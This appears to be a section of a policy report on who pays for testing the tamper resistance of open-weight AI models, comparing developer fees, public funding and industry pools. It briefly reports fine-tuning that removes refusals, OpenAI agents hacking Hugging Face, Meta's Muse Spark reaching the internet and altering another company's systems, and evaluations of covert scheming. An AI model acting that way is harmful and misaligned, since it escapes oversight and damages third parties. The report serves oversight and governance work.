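There is a good case against paying to certify safeguards that almost certainly won't hold. All 21 models in TamperBench failed. Running the basic screen on each of the 37 model families in Paskov's study would cost about $3.4 million, mostly to confirm that they fail as expected. The same money could pay for research on safeguards that might work.

The main reply is that an attack's result can inform the release decision even if the safeguard fails. OpenAI knew it could train away gpt-oss's refusals, and it wanted to know how dangerous the model would be afterwards. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests, and Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights. Governments also measure capability without certifying any safeguard. In tests published by NIST, the American standards agency, Kimi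 K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 attempts, while the most capable models managed it in 20 on average.

This reply justifies measuring the worst case, but not a full certification campaign. To measure capability, a certifier needs only one tampered model that complies with requests and has kept its abilities. The basic screen, a full evaluation of one model and a human baseline would cost about $157,000, a fifth of the price of the broad sweep. This test might have found most of the danger in gpt-oss, because the cheap part of the attack accounted for most of the gain in biology, though other models may differ.

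Whether more testing is worth buying depends on how likely it is to change the release decision. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a deep campaign would reveal a danger that the $157,000 test missed, and that the releaser would then keep the weights private. The extra $1.8 million is worth spending if releasing such a model would cause more than $90 million of expected harm. A pandemic or a major cyberattack could easily cause more harm than that, but the campaign can't prevent any of it if the releaser intends to publish whatever the result. Before buying a deep campaign, the releaser should therefore state which results would stop the release.

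## Developer fees

The most direct way to pay for a test campaign is to charge the releaser. Economists call this arrangement issuer-pays, after the companies and governments that issue bonds and pay agencies to rate them. A certifier could charge each releaser what its own tests cost, charge everyone the same, or charge by size:

actual-cost fee = cost of testing that releaser's model

flat fee = total cost of testing all models ÷ number of models

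scaled fee = total cost × that releaser's share of all training compute, or of all revenue

Suppose three hypothetical releasers each want a broad sweep in the same year. The small one is a nonprofit with a 7-billion-parameter model, $5 million a year in grants and no sales. The middle one is a company with a 1-trillion-parameter model and $100 million in sales. The large one has a model the size of Kimi K3 and $2 billion in sales. On the earlier estimates, the three sweeps would cost $2.65 million in total. The table assumes that all three models were trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their active parameters.

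| Way of setting the fee | Small releaser | Middle releaser | Large releaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cost | $480,000 | $771,000 | $1.4 million |
| Flat | $884,000 | $884,000 | $884,000 |
| Scaled by training compute | $130,000 | $593,000 | $1.93 million |
| Scaled by revenue | $0 | $126,000 | $2.52 million |

Under the actual-cost fee, the nonprofit would pay almost 10% of its budget and the large company would pay 0.07% of its sales. A flat fee would stop releasers with weak safeguards from paying the least, but it is the worst of the four fees for the nonprofit, which would pay $404,000 more than its tests cost. The large company would pay $516,000 less than its tests cost.

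Scaling the fee by training compute helps the nonprofit, and the certifier can calculate the fee before testing starts. But compute is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is and how much its developer can pay. A developer can make a capable model with little compute by training it on a stronger model's answers, and a university that used a lot of compute may have relied on donated processors.

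Scaling fees by revenue matches ability to pay most closely. However, in this example the large company would supply 95% of the certifier's income, compared with 53% under actual-cost fees, so the certifier would have much more to lose by failing that company's model.

### What drug companies pay for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviewing their products since Congress authorised the fees in 1992. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* gives the rates for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The fee is $4,600,753 for an application that needs clinical data and half that for one that doesn't. Companies also pay $416,857 a year for each approved product, up to five products per application. The law sets the fees so that applications bring in 20% of the revenue and the annual charges 80%, according to the previous year's notice in the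 Federal Register. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* reports base revenue for the year of about $1.52 billion before inflation and other adjustments.

The company pays the application fee when it applies, and the fee covers a review of its evidence, whatever the FDA then decides. The FDA refunds 75% if it refuses to accept the application for filing, or if the company withdraws the application before that decision. If the FDA accepts an application but doesn't approve the drug, the company can resubmit it without paying again.

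A certifier could copy the advance payment, which would stop a releaser from withholding money after a bad result. Free resubmission would be much harder to copy. A drug reviewer can concentrate on what the company has changed, but a certifier would have to repeat most of its attacks on a revised safeguard, at nearly the full cost.

The FDA can waive fees when doing so would protect public health, when a small business is submitting its first application, or when limited resources would make the fee a significant barrier to innovation. Some applications are exempt from the start, including those for most drugs that treat only rare diseases. Similar rules could cover nonprofits that release open-weight models.

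The drug fee is not directly comparable because it excludes clinical trials, which companies pay for separately. Those trials correspond to the attacks in a test campaign. The FDA's review is therefore most like the review of a developer's own tests, estimated earlier at $45,000, while the $1.96 million deep campaign is closer to a trial.

Drug companies also have stronger reasons to pay than open-weight developers do. A drug company can't legally sell a new drug without approval, and it expects to recoup the fee from sales. An open-weight developer can usually release a model without anyone's approval and may earn nothing from it.

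The annual charge is the most attractive part to copy because it could pay for retests, estimated earlier at $268,000 a year. A releaser can't recall its weights, so it couldn't end the charge as a drug company can, by discontinuing the product. The certifier would have to let the releaser stop paying and then mark the certificate as no longer maintained.

### What validating a cryptographic module costs

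In the United States, NIST checks cryptographic modules, which are hardware or software that encrypts data, against a federal standard called FIPS 140-3. The vendor first has an accredited private laboratory test the module, and the laboratory sends its report to NIST. NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) explains that NIST and the laboratory each charge for their own part of the work.

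NIST's part is cheap: according to NIST, a full submission has cost $16,000 at the lowest of four security levels and $19,000 at the highest since January 2025. NIST adds $3,000 or $4,000 if the report takes extra time because it is complicated or badly prepared. Base fees for modifying a validated module are lower, from nothing to $5,500. NIST adjusts its charges to reflect its operating costs, and the fee for the lowest level has doubled from $8,000 in October 2019.

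NIST's *Modules In Process List* states that the laboratory must pay before the review can begin, and that NIST then assigns the report when it has staff available, so the vendor may still have to wait after the fee is paid. A developer releasing an open-weight model might not accept the same terms, because a long wait could leave the model out of date before testing finished.

The division of labour would suit AI certification better than the price would. The releaser could pay a private laboratory to run the attacks, while a public body checked whether the laboratory had tried hard enough. The public body's fee could be fairly small, and a surcharge like NIST's would give laboratories a reason to document their work properly.

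A cryptography laboratory tests against a written standard, so it knows when it has finished, but nobody has written such a standard for tamper resistance. Without one, a public reviewer would have to judge whether the laboratory's engineers were competent and whether they had left out an important attack. That would take far more expertise than checking a report against a list of requirements.

Vendors accept the cost partly because US federal agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive information. Validation also expires, and NIST scheduled the remaining certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list after September 21, 2026. A certifier of open-weight models could retire certificates in the same way when a better attack makes the old tests inadequate.

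### The case for charging releasers

The releaser of a model decides whether to publish it, gets the attention or business that follows, and creates a risk for people who had no say. It seems fair that the releaser pay to find out how large that risk is. If taxpayers paid instead, a profitable company could publish many weakly protected models and leave the public with both the testing bill and the risk.

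Fees would also make testing capacity grow with the number of releases. At the release rate in Paskov's study, about 28 model families a year, fees set at cost would bring in about $2.5 million a year if every family got a basic screen, or about $21 million if every family got a broad sweep. A certifier with that income could hire staff without waiting for money from a legislature or a donor. Capacity would still lag behind income, because few people can lead such work and collecting fees wouldn't add to their number.

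Unlike flat fees, actual-cost fees also encourage releasers to make testing cheaper. A releaser might prepare its model to run on the certifier's computers, supply a version that already complies with every request, or stop claiming protections that it doesn't expect to survive fine-tuning.

The fairness argument doesn't determine how much to charge. A testing fee covers only the cost of the tests, so unlike a pollution tax, it doesn't rise with the potential damage. Two models of the same size would cost about the same to certify, even if one was harmless and the other could help someone build a weapon. A fee can therefore pay for information about risk but do little to discourage risky releases, since a developer willing to publish regardless of the results would treat it as another expense.

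### Whether paid assessors please their clients

An assessor that depends on fees has a reason to keep its clients happy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that besides the payment for a single report, an auditor has to wonder whether clients will stop hiring it if the report is critical. Andrew Freedman of Fathom fears that evaluators who rely on large AI companies for revenue would start "rubber-stamping" their work.

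Credit ratings provide some of the best evidence, because the big agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. In a 2012 article in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. The difference disappeared after S&P also began charging them. S&P gave higher ratings than before only to bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in larger fees.

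Competition between agencies may make this worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, the two established agencies issued higher ratings that predicted default less accurately. If releasers could choose among several certifiers, they might likewise favour the one that tests with the weakest attacks.

The evidence is mixed. In 2003, Federal Reserve economists Covitz and Harrison tested whether rating agencies delayed downgrades to protect their clients. They concluded that the agencies' concern for their reputations outweighed the conflict of interest. But the study predates the 2008 financial crisis, when many highly rated mortgage securities failed, so it is weak support for relying on reputation alone.

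Reputation might discipline certifiers of open-weight models better than it did bond rating agencies. An investor may wait years to learn whether a bond defaults, and even a well-rated bond sometimes does. Anyone can attack a certified open-weight model the day it comes out. If a student breaks its safeguards for $500 after a certifier reported that they had survived a $1 million campaign, the certifier was clearly incompetent or lenient. That check fails if attackers keep their successes secret, as the most dangerous ones would.

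A government could also change the terms on which certifiers compete. It could assign a certifier to each model so that releasers couldn't shop around, require payment in advance, and give the certifier the right to publish a failing result. Fathom proposes that governments license independent verification organisations. CNBC reports that California's governor recently signed two bills on such organisations, one that sets up a framework for them and another that creates a register of AI auditors. A common fund could go further by removing the direct payment from releasers to certifiers.

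### Payment and access at the AI companies

The best-known nonprofit assessors often refuse developers' money. The clearest case is METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that they took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment, in line with METR's standard policy. They did accept free credits for using OpenAI's models, and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. That is more than half the estimated cost of a broad sweep, although the credits probably cost OpenAI less than their list price.

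METR could refuse payment because donors support it. CNBC reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

Wijk and colleagues refused payment but still had some reason to be gentle. In a footnote, they say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. An assessor that depends on a developer's goodwill for access has some of the same incentives as one that depends on the developer for money. Compulsory testing would weaken both kinds of dependence.

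On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would work inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. The agreements cover OpenAI's own models and internal systems, not open-weight certification, but they show the terms a leading developer currently accepts.

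| Assessor | Task | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Unclear | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR's standard policy is to take none | OpenAI could redact METR's August report; the new terms are unclear |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | None, but OpenAI covers computing | One report, limited to released models |
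| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most explicit about money. Neither the nonprofit nor its staff will accept payment for the six-week pilot, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices, infrastructure and a temporary workspace. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can report those requests and whether OpenAI granted them. It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an OpenAI oversight committee will receive the full findings.

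Apollo Research has negotiated similar rights to explain the limits on its work. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

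The Goodfire agreement looks most like ordinary consultancy, as thezvi argues, because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A possible takeover could influence an assessor far more than a fee, so independence rules need to cover investments and job offers as well as payments.

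Critics focused on access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say over much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

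A certifier of open-weight models would have less to negotiate. Once it had the unreleased weights, it could rent its own processors and run its attacks without the releaser watching or supplying credits. After release, it wouldn't need the releaser's cooperation.

Some developers do pay. CNBC reports that Anthropic will directly fund staff from Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture, to test its safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. OpenAI said earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that it sometimes paid private consultants but didn't make payment conditional on their findings. Consultants paid on those terms keep their fee whatever they find, but an unfavorable finding could still lose them future work.

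AVERI is a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it refuses money from frontier AI companies and their executives and took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind, but it accepts model credits from six companies, including Google DeepMind. Credits may be nearly as valuable as cash to an assessor with a small budget, so a certifier should disclose both.

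### Releasers with nothing to charge against

A fee based on revenue raises nothing from a developer that gives its model away and sells nothing else. Other kinds of fee would still apply, but the developer might have no way to pay them. A university, for example, can't pass the cost on to users who downloaded the model for free, and a research grant may not cover a six-figure charge that didn't exist when the researchers applied.

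This objection is weak when applied to large companies. A company that gives away its weights may still make money from advertising, processors or cloud computing, and the free model may help it sell them. The certifier could base the fee on the whole corporate group's revenue, but it would have to stop companies from avoiding the fee by publishing through a small subsidiary or a friendly nonprofit.

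That answer doesn't help genuinely noncommercial releasers. Either someone else pays for their tests or they go without a certificate. In the three-releaser example, exempting the nonprofit would add $480,000 to the bills of the other two, an increase of about 22%. The two companies might tolerate that, but the increase would be much larger if most applicants were exempt.

### Fees as a barrier to competitors

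Fixed costs favour large firms. Under the flat fee above, the nonprofit would pay nearly 18% of its budget, while the large company would pay 0.04% of its sales. The large company could benefit if the fee kept smaller competitors out. Scaling the fee by revenue would solve most of this problem but would make the certifier more dependent on its largest clients.

One objection to charging a fee only on open-weight models is that it would raise the costs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's cheapest competitors while exempting the two companies' own closed models. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an Axios report that in July 2026 both companies were warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. It also cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months.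 Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments shouldn't let the companies form "a safety cartel".

Von Thun also thinks many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, sees both safety concerns and commercial anxiety behind their calls to slow development. A company can be right about a risk and still profit from the rule it proposes, so it makes sense to examine the rule itself. A fair scheme would charge closed-model developers for tests suited to their products and bar the applicant's competitors from choosing the attacks.

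The fee is also a bigger barrier for releasers that spend less on training. If the three models had each trained on 15 trillion tokens at 40% utilisation and $4.50 per GPU-hour, the final training runs would have cost about $2 million, $9 million and $30 million. A broad sweep at actual cost would add 24% to the small releaser's training bill and 5% to the large one's. The fee alone is unlikely to keep a well-funded company out of the market, but it could easily stop a university from seeking a certificate.

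### Developers who publish without paying

A voluntary scheme can't charge a developer that doesn't join, and a national law may not apply to one abroad. Developers who pay for certification would then release their models later and at greater cost than competitors who don't, and an attacker could still choose an uncertified model.

Nonpayers would also make the scheme more expensive for everyone else. Suppose a certifier has $3 million a year in fixed costs for permanent staff, secure facilities and software, and divides them equally among the developers' fees. If all 28 model families a year took part, each would pay about $107,000 towards those costs. If only five did, each would pay $600,000, and some might then leave. The FDA avoids this problem because a company can't sell a new drug in the United States without applying.

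The usual reply is to give developers a reason to want the certificate. Government agencies could require one before using an open-weight model, as they do for cryptographic modules. Insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use certified models, and hosting sites could display the certificate or decline to carry models without one. These measures could also persuade foreign developers who want American or European customers to seek certification.

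Developer fees would do little about an anonymous group that uploads weights to a file-sharing network and wants no customers. Certification can't make such a model safer, whoever pays for it. If governments want to know how dangerous the model is, someone other than its developer will have to pay for the tests.

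## Public funding

Governments could pay for testing, because most of the people it protects have nothing to do with the release. If a criminal uses a retrained model to attack a hospital, the patients suffer even if the hospital never used the model. An organization that releases a model gets only part of the benefit of testing it, so it will tend to pay for too few tests.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a $771,000 broad sweep would bring a releaser $200,000 in extra business and spare everyone else $3 million in expected harm. The sweep is worth about four times its price, yet the releaser would lose $571,000 by buying it. Published results also help people who paid nothing, because other releasers learn which safeguards to avoid, and insurers and governments learn what the model can do. Once published, test results come close to what economists call a public good, since one person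 can benefit from them without leaving less for others and nobody can easily shut anyone out.

Governments already pay for some safety testing of commercial products. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives the example of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. However, carmakers can recall unsafe cars, so a late test result does less damage for cars than for open-weight models.

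### Whether taxpayers would be subsidising rich companies

Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay to test a product when the company that makes it has $2 billion in sales and could easily afford the test. They might object more if the company is foreign.

The objection to public funding is stronger for certificates than for measurements of danger. A certificate helps the company releasing the model win customers, so the company should pay for it. But measuring what the model can do without its refusals mainly helps the people at risk, and the company might prefer that nobody did it. A government that tests a foreign model this way is buying information for its own citizens.

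Governments could therefore pay for the $157,000 worst-case capability test described earlier, while a releaser that wanted a certificate would pay for the rest. At 28 model families a year, the public share would be about $4.4 million annually. A government could also recover its share from large companies and waive it for nonprofits, though it would struggle to collect from a foreign developer that didn't need access to its market.

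### What existing budgets would buy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has much more money than its American counterpart. DSIT, the British science and technology department, plans to give it £60 million a year ($81 million at $1.35 to the pound) from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets $10 million a year, according to AP, which reports that the government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In June 2026, its parent agency, NIST, put CAISI's budget at $11 million and said the President's fiscal year 2027 request would raise it to $28 million.

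Both institutes have many other duties, so the table assumes that each spends 10% of its budget on testing open-weight models. Each column shows how many complete campaigns of one kind that share would buy if the institute ran no other kind.

| Annual budget | 10% share | Basic screens | Broad sweeps | Deep campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, £60 million | $8.1 million | 89 | 10 | 4 |
| CAISI, $11 million | $1.1 million | 12 | 1 | 0 |
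| CAISI as requested, $28 million | $2.8 million | 30 | 3 | 1 |

With a tenth of its budget, AISI could screen every new model family and have more than $5 million left. CAISI couldn't screen even half of them with a tenth of its own. British public-sector salaries would cut the cost of a deep campaign by about $200,000, but AISI still couldn't afford more than four.

Testing in stages would let the same budget cover more models. At the earlier example's expected cost of $346,000 per model, testing all 28 families would cost $9.7 million a year, which is 12% of AISI's budget but 88% of CAISI's. The worst-case capability tests alone would take 5% of AISI's budget and 40% of CAISI's.

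In 2025 the European Union's AI Office announced a tender worth about €9 million for outside help with some of its evaluations and other technical work on AI safety, on subjects including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. At an assumed $1.15 to the euro, the whole sum would buy 13 broad sweeps or five deep campaigns. But some of the money would go to work such as modelling risks and building evaluation tools, leaving much less for attacks on individual models.

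Research grants are usually too small to pay for a full campaign. AISI's first Challenge Fund offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. The largest grant, about $270,000, would pay for two basic screens or roughly a third of a broad sweep. It may be better spent on developing a new attack method that many certifiers would then use.

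### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 two governments paid for UK AISI and CAISI to jointly test Kimi K3, the largest of the models in the earlier cost estimates. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model and four days before the date by which it planned to publish the weights.

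The agencies used two tests. One of them, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, measures how well models can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models earn credit for progress towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit.

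The other test simulated an attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack.

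The assessment measured K3's existing cyber capability and reported no fine-tuning. K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting the attacks, so refusals didn't hide much of its ability on these tests. But the results don't show how much capability further training might add, and they don't cover biology. Fine-tuning K3 before its weights became public would have required Moonshot's cooperation. Even with that cooperation, a broad set of fine-tuning runs would have been hard to finish in the eleven days between the two planned releases.

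The agencies ran only some of their usual cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they call the results preliminary. Still, the agencies gave network defenders useful information within a week. A public body that wanted to certify tamper resistance would need many more staff and much earlier access to the weights.

### Why the White House left open models out

The US government chose a narrower approach for its own reviews. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to advanced models for cybersecurity testing. Officials described the framework to companies on August 4. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open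 models after release. The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, relaying a Bloomberg report, said the exclusion applied to Chinese models too.

The decision may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, wrote that officials at the same meeting said they were considering adding open-weight models. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached the capabilities of the leading closed models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the White House carried out that plan. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that the framework was still confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who took part.

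Some reasons for the exclusion are practical. Tech Brew suggests that a safety review would have little effect when anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards. A voluntary scheme also depends on developers cooperating, which Chinese developers may not do. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen."

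Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University, writing for Tech Policy Press, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea because they help competition, but doesn't think this justifies exempting them from safety reviews.

MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, the closed version 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to release the weights of version 1.2. It would be odd to exempt the newer model, because its weights are being released, from a test that the government thinks its predecessor needed.

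MacCarthy also argues that people can remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them through the developer's service. This reply is weaker because the developer can watch for such attempts and cut off access. A better answer to Tech Brew's point is that the reviewers could test a helpful-only version, with the refusals already removed.

The framework's 30-day review period would suit that kind of test because it leaves time for a basic screen and a capability evaluation. It is too short for the middle-case deep campaign, which would take a team of eight about three months. For an open-weight model, those 30 days are also the last chance to keep the weights private after a bad result. But a review matters much less if the releaser can ignore it. MacCarthy would ban models that fail and enforce the ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. He admits that facilities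 abroad would be hard to reach without international cooperation.

An earlier recommendation from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, was more favourable to testing. It advised the federal government to collect evidence about powerful open-weight models, standardise testing and auditing, and require both if appropriate.

### Grants of computing time

Governments can also support testing by giving testers time on public computers such as Isambard, which O'Brien's team used. Britain's public computing capacity is growing. DSIT reports the launch of the Isambard-AI supercomputer at the University of Bristol, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes funding for a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, which provides computing for research.

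A grant of this kind would cover very different shares of the three campaigns' costs. In the table, the grant is assumed to pay for all the attack and evaluation compute on the 1-trillion-parameter model.

| | Basic screen | Broad sweep | Deep campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing covered by the grant | $25,000 | $345,000 | $1.07 million |
| Costs still to pay | $66,000 | $426,000 | $880,000 |
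| Share covered | 27% | 45% | 55% |

The remaining costs are wages, expert tests, security and overhead. A university with free computing would still need $426,000 in cash for a broad sweep. The grant could cover less than the table shows if the public cluster isn't secure enough to hold unreleased weights or dangerous tampered models.

Timing is also a problem, because a tester may have to apply for computing time months ahead and then wait in a queue, while a releaser may offer its final weights only a few weeks before publication. A government that wanted public clusters to support certification would need to reserve some time on them, in blocks large enough to hold the biggest models. Fully fine-tuning Kimi K3, for example, takes at least 560 H100s at once, regardless of how many hours a grant provides.

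One advantage of granting certifiers GPU-hours instead of cash is that it protects them from rising rental prices. After prices rose in 2026, a fixed cash grant bought fewer GPU-hours, but a certifier with a grant of GPU-hours could still run the attacks it had planned.

### Annual budgets and political direction

Public funding makes the certifier depend on politicians instead of the releaser. AISI has the more predictable budget because DSIT has published allocations covering four years. But £60 million would buy about 6% less in 2029/30 than in 2026/27 if inflation were 2% a year.

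CAISI's position is much less secure. The explanatory statement for the fiscal year 2026 budget, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provided "up to" $10 million for work through CAISI. The President then asked for more than twice as much, but the House of Representatives would cut funding for NIST's research programmes by $119 million, to $725 million in 2027, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. If Congress accepted both figures, other NIST programmes would have to lose more than that. Computing grants are similarly uncertain, because the National Science Foundation, which has supported open models from the American nonprofit AI2, would lose 20% of its budget under the House bill and nearly 55% under the President's request, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

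A campaign that needs specialist staff is difficult to run on funding that might lapse at the end of the fiscal year, because few engineers would leave an AI company for a job that insecure.

Political control can also affect what a public tester examines and publishes. AP reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next had resigned after a few months. Two former officials told AP that the government had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, although others think closer ties might bring the centre more influence and money. NIST's description of the proposed budget increase stresses American dominance in AI over foreign competitors, which would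 give some readers a reason to doubt even an accurate report that was harsh on a Chinese model.

American politics can affect AISI too. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, relaying a Politico report, says the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Anthropic didn't provide Claude Mythos 5.1, though AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. If the White House made a similar request about an American open-weight model, AISI could have to wait until the weights were public to test it.

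A public institute may also use private money. The UK government says OpenAI is contributing £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, an AISI programme that has over £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI, for research into making AI act as its developers intend. The programme pays for research, so the money isn't a fee for a favourable test result. But if AISI started certifying OpenAI's open-weight models, it would have to keep such contributions away from the staff who decided whether the models passed.

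Legislators could reduce these risks by funding a certifying agency for several years at a time. They could also require it to test any model that reaches a set capability level and to publish the result by a fixed date. The agency would then need a legal reason to withhold a finding, such as the danger of revealing how an attack worked. Outsiders who could pay for the attacks could check its results after a model's release, but until then they would have to rely on the agency.

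## Shared industry pools

Developers could also share the cost of testing by contributing to a pool that pays the certifiers, so no certifier would take money from the developer whose model it tested. Anthropic favours pooled or government funding for evaluators in the long term, but nobody appears to have set up such a pool for open-weight models.

In a workable design, every developer above a certain size would pay a yearly levy to an administrator that sells no AI products. The administrator would publish its test plan before collecting the money, so that members couldn't cut testing after learning whose model it would cover. A developer planning an open-weight release would notify the administrator, who would pick a certifier at random from those on an approved list with no recent ties to that developer. The pool would pay the certifier a fixed fee that covers the whole attack budget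 and doesn't depend on the result.

The developer would see the findings first and have about a week to correct factual errors and ask the certifier to remove details that would help an attacker. The administrator would then publish the result, with or without the developer's agreement. Other members of the pool would see only what the public sees, because they compete with the developer and could learn a lot from its unreleased weights.

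If the model failed, the developer could fix the safeguard and apply again, withdraw the claim, or release the model anyway with the failure on record. A voluntary pool couldn't stop the release, but it could charge for retests. It probably should, because otherwise a developer could keep submitting weak safeguards at the other members' expense.

### What each developer would pay

Suppose the pool gives 28 model families a year a basic screen, continues to a broad sweep for eight of them, and then to a deep campaign for two of the eight. On the earlier estimates, the screens would cost $2.5 million, the sweeps another $5.4 million and the deep runs $2.4 million. Having a second certifier repeat one broad sweep as a check would add $771,000. With about $860,000 for administration and a reserve, the pool would need $12 million a year. Each member's share could depend on its revenue from AI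 or on the computing it used for training:

revenue levy = $12 million × member's AI revenue ÷ all members' AI revenue

compute levy = $12 million × member's training compute ÷ all members' training compute

The table applies both formulas to an invented industry of 28 developers. Its open-weight models are the same three sizes as in the example of developer fees, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. Each closed-model company used 5 × 10^26 operations, about 53 times as many as the large open-weight company. The last two columns show what happens if the closed-model companies don't contribute.

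| Developer | Number | Revenue levy | Compute levy | Revenue levy, open-weight only | Compute levy, open-weight only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model company, $30 billion in sales | 2 | $5.2 million | $5.6 million | – | – |
| Large open-weight company, $2 billion | 4 | $348,000 | $105,000 | $2.7 million | $1.5 million |
| Middle open-weight company, $100 million | 10 | $17,000 | $32,000 | $133,000 | $468,000 |
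| Nonprofit with no sales | 12 | $0 | $7,000 | $0 | $102,000 |

For most members, whether the closed-model companies pay matters more than which formula the pool uses. The revenue levy is $174 per $1 million of sales if those companies pay and $1,333 if they don't. They could fairly object to paying for tests of other people's products, so they would probably want the pool to test their own models too, which would raise the budget.

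### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on paying assessors from a pool comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 plants, mostly textile factories, that had to submit a pollution audit every year. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

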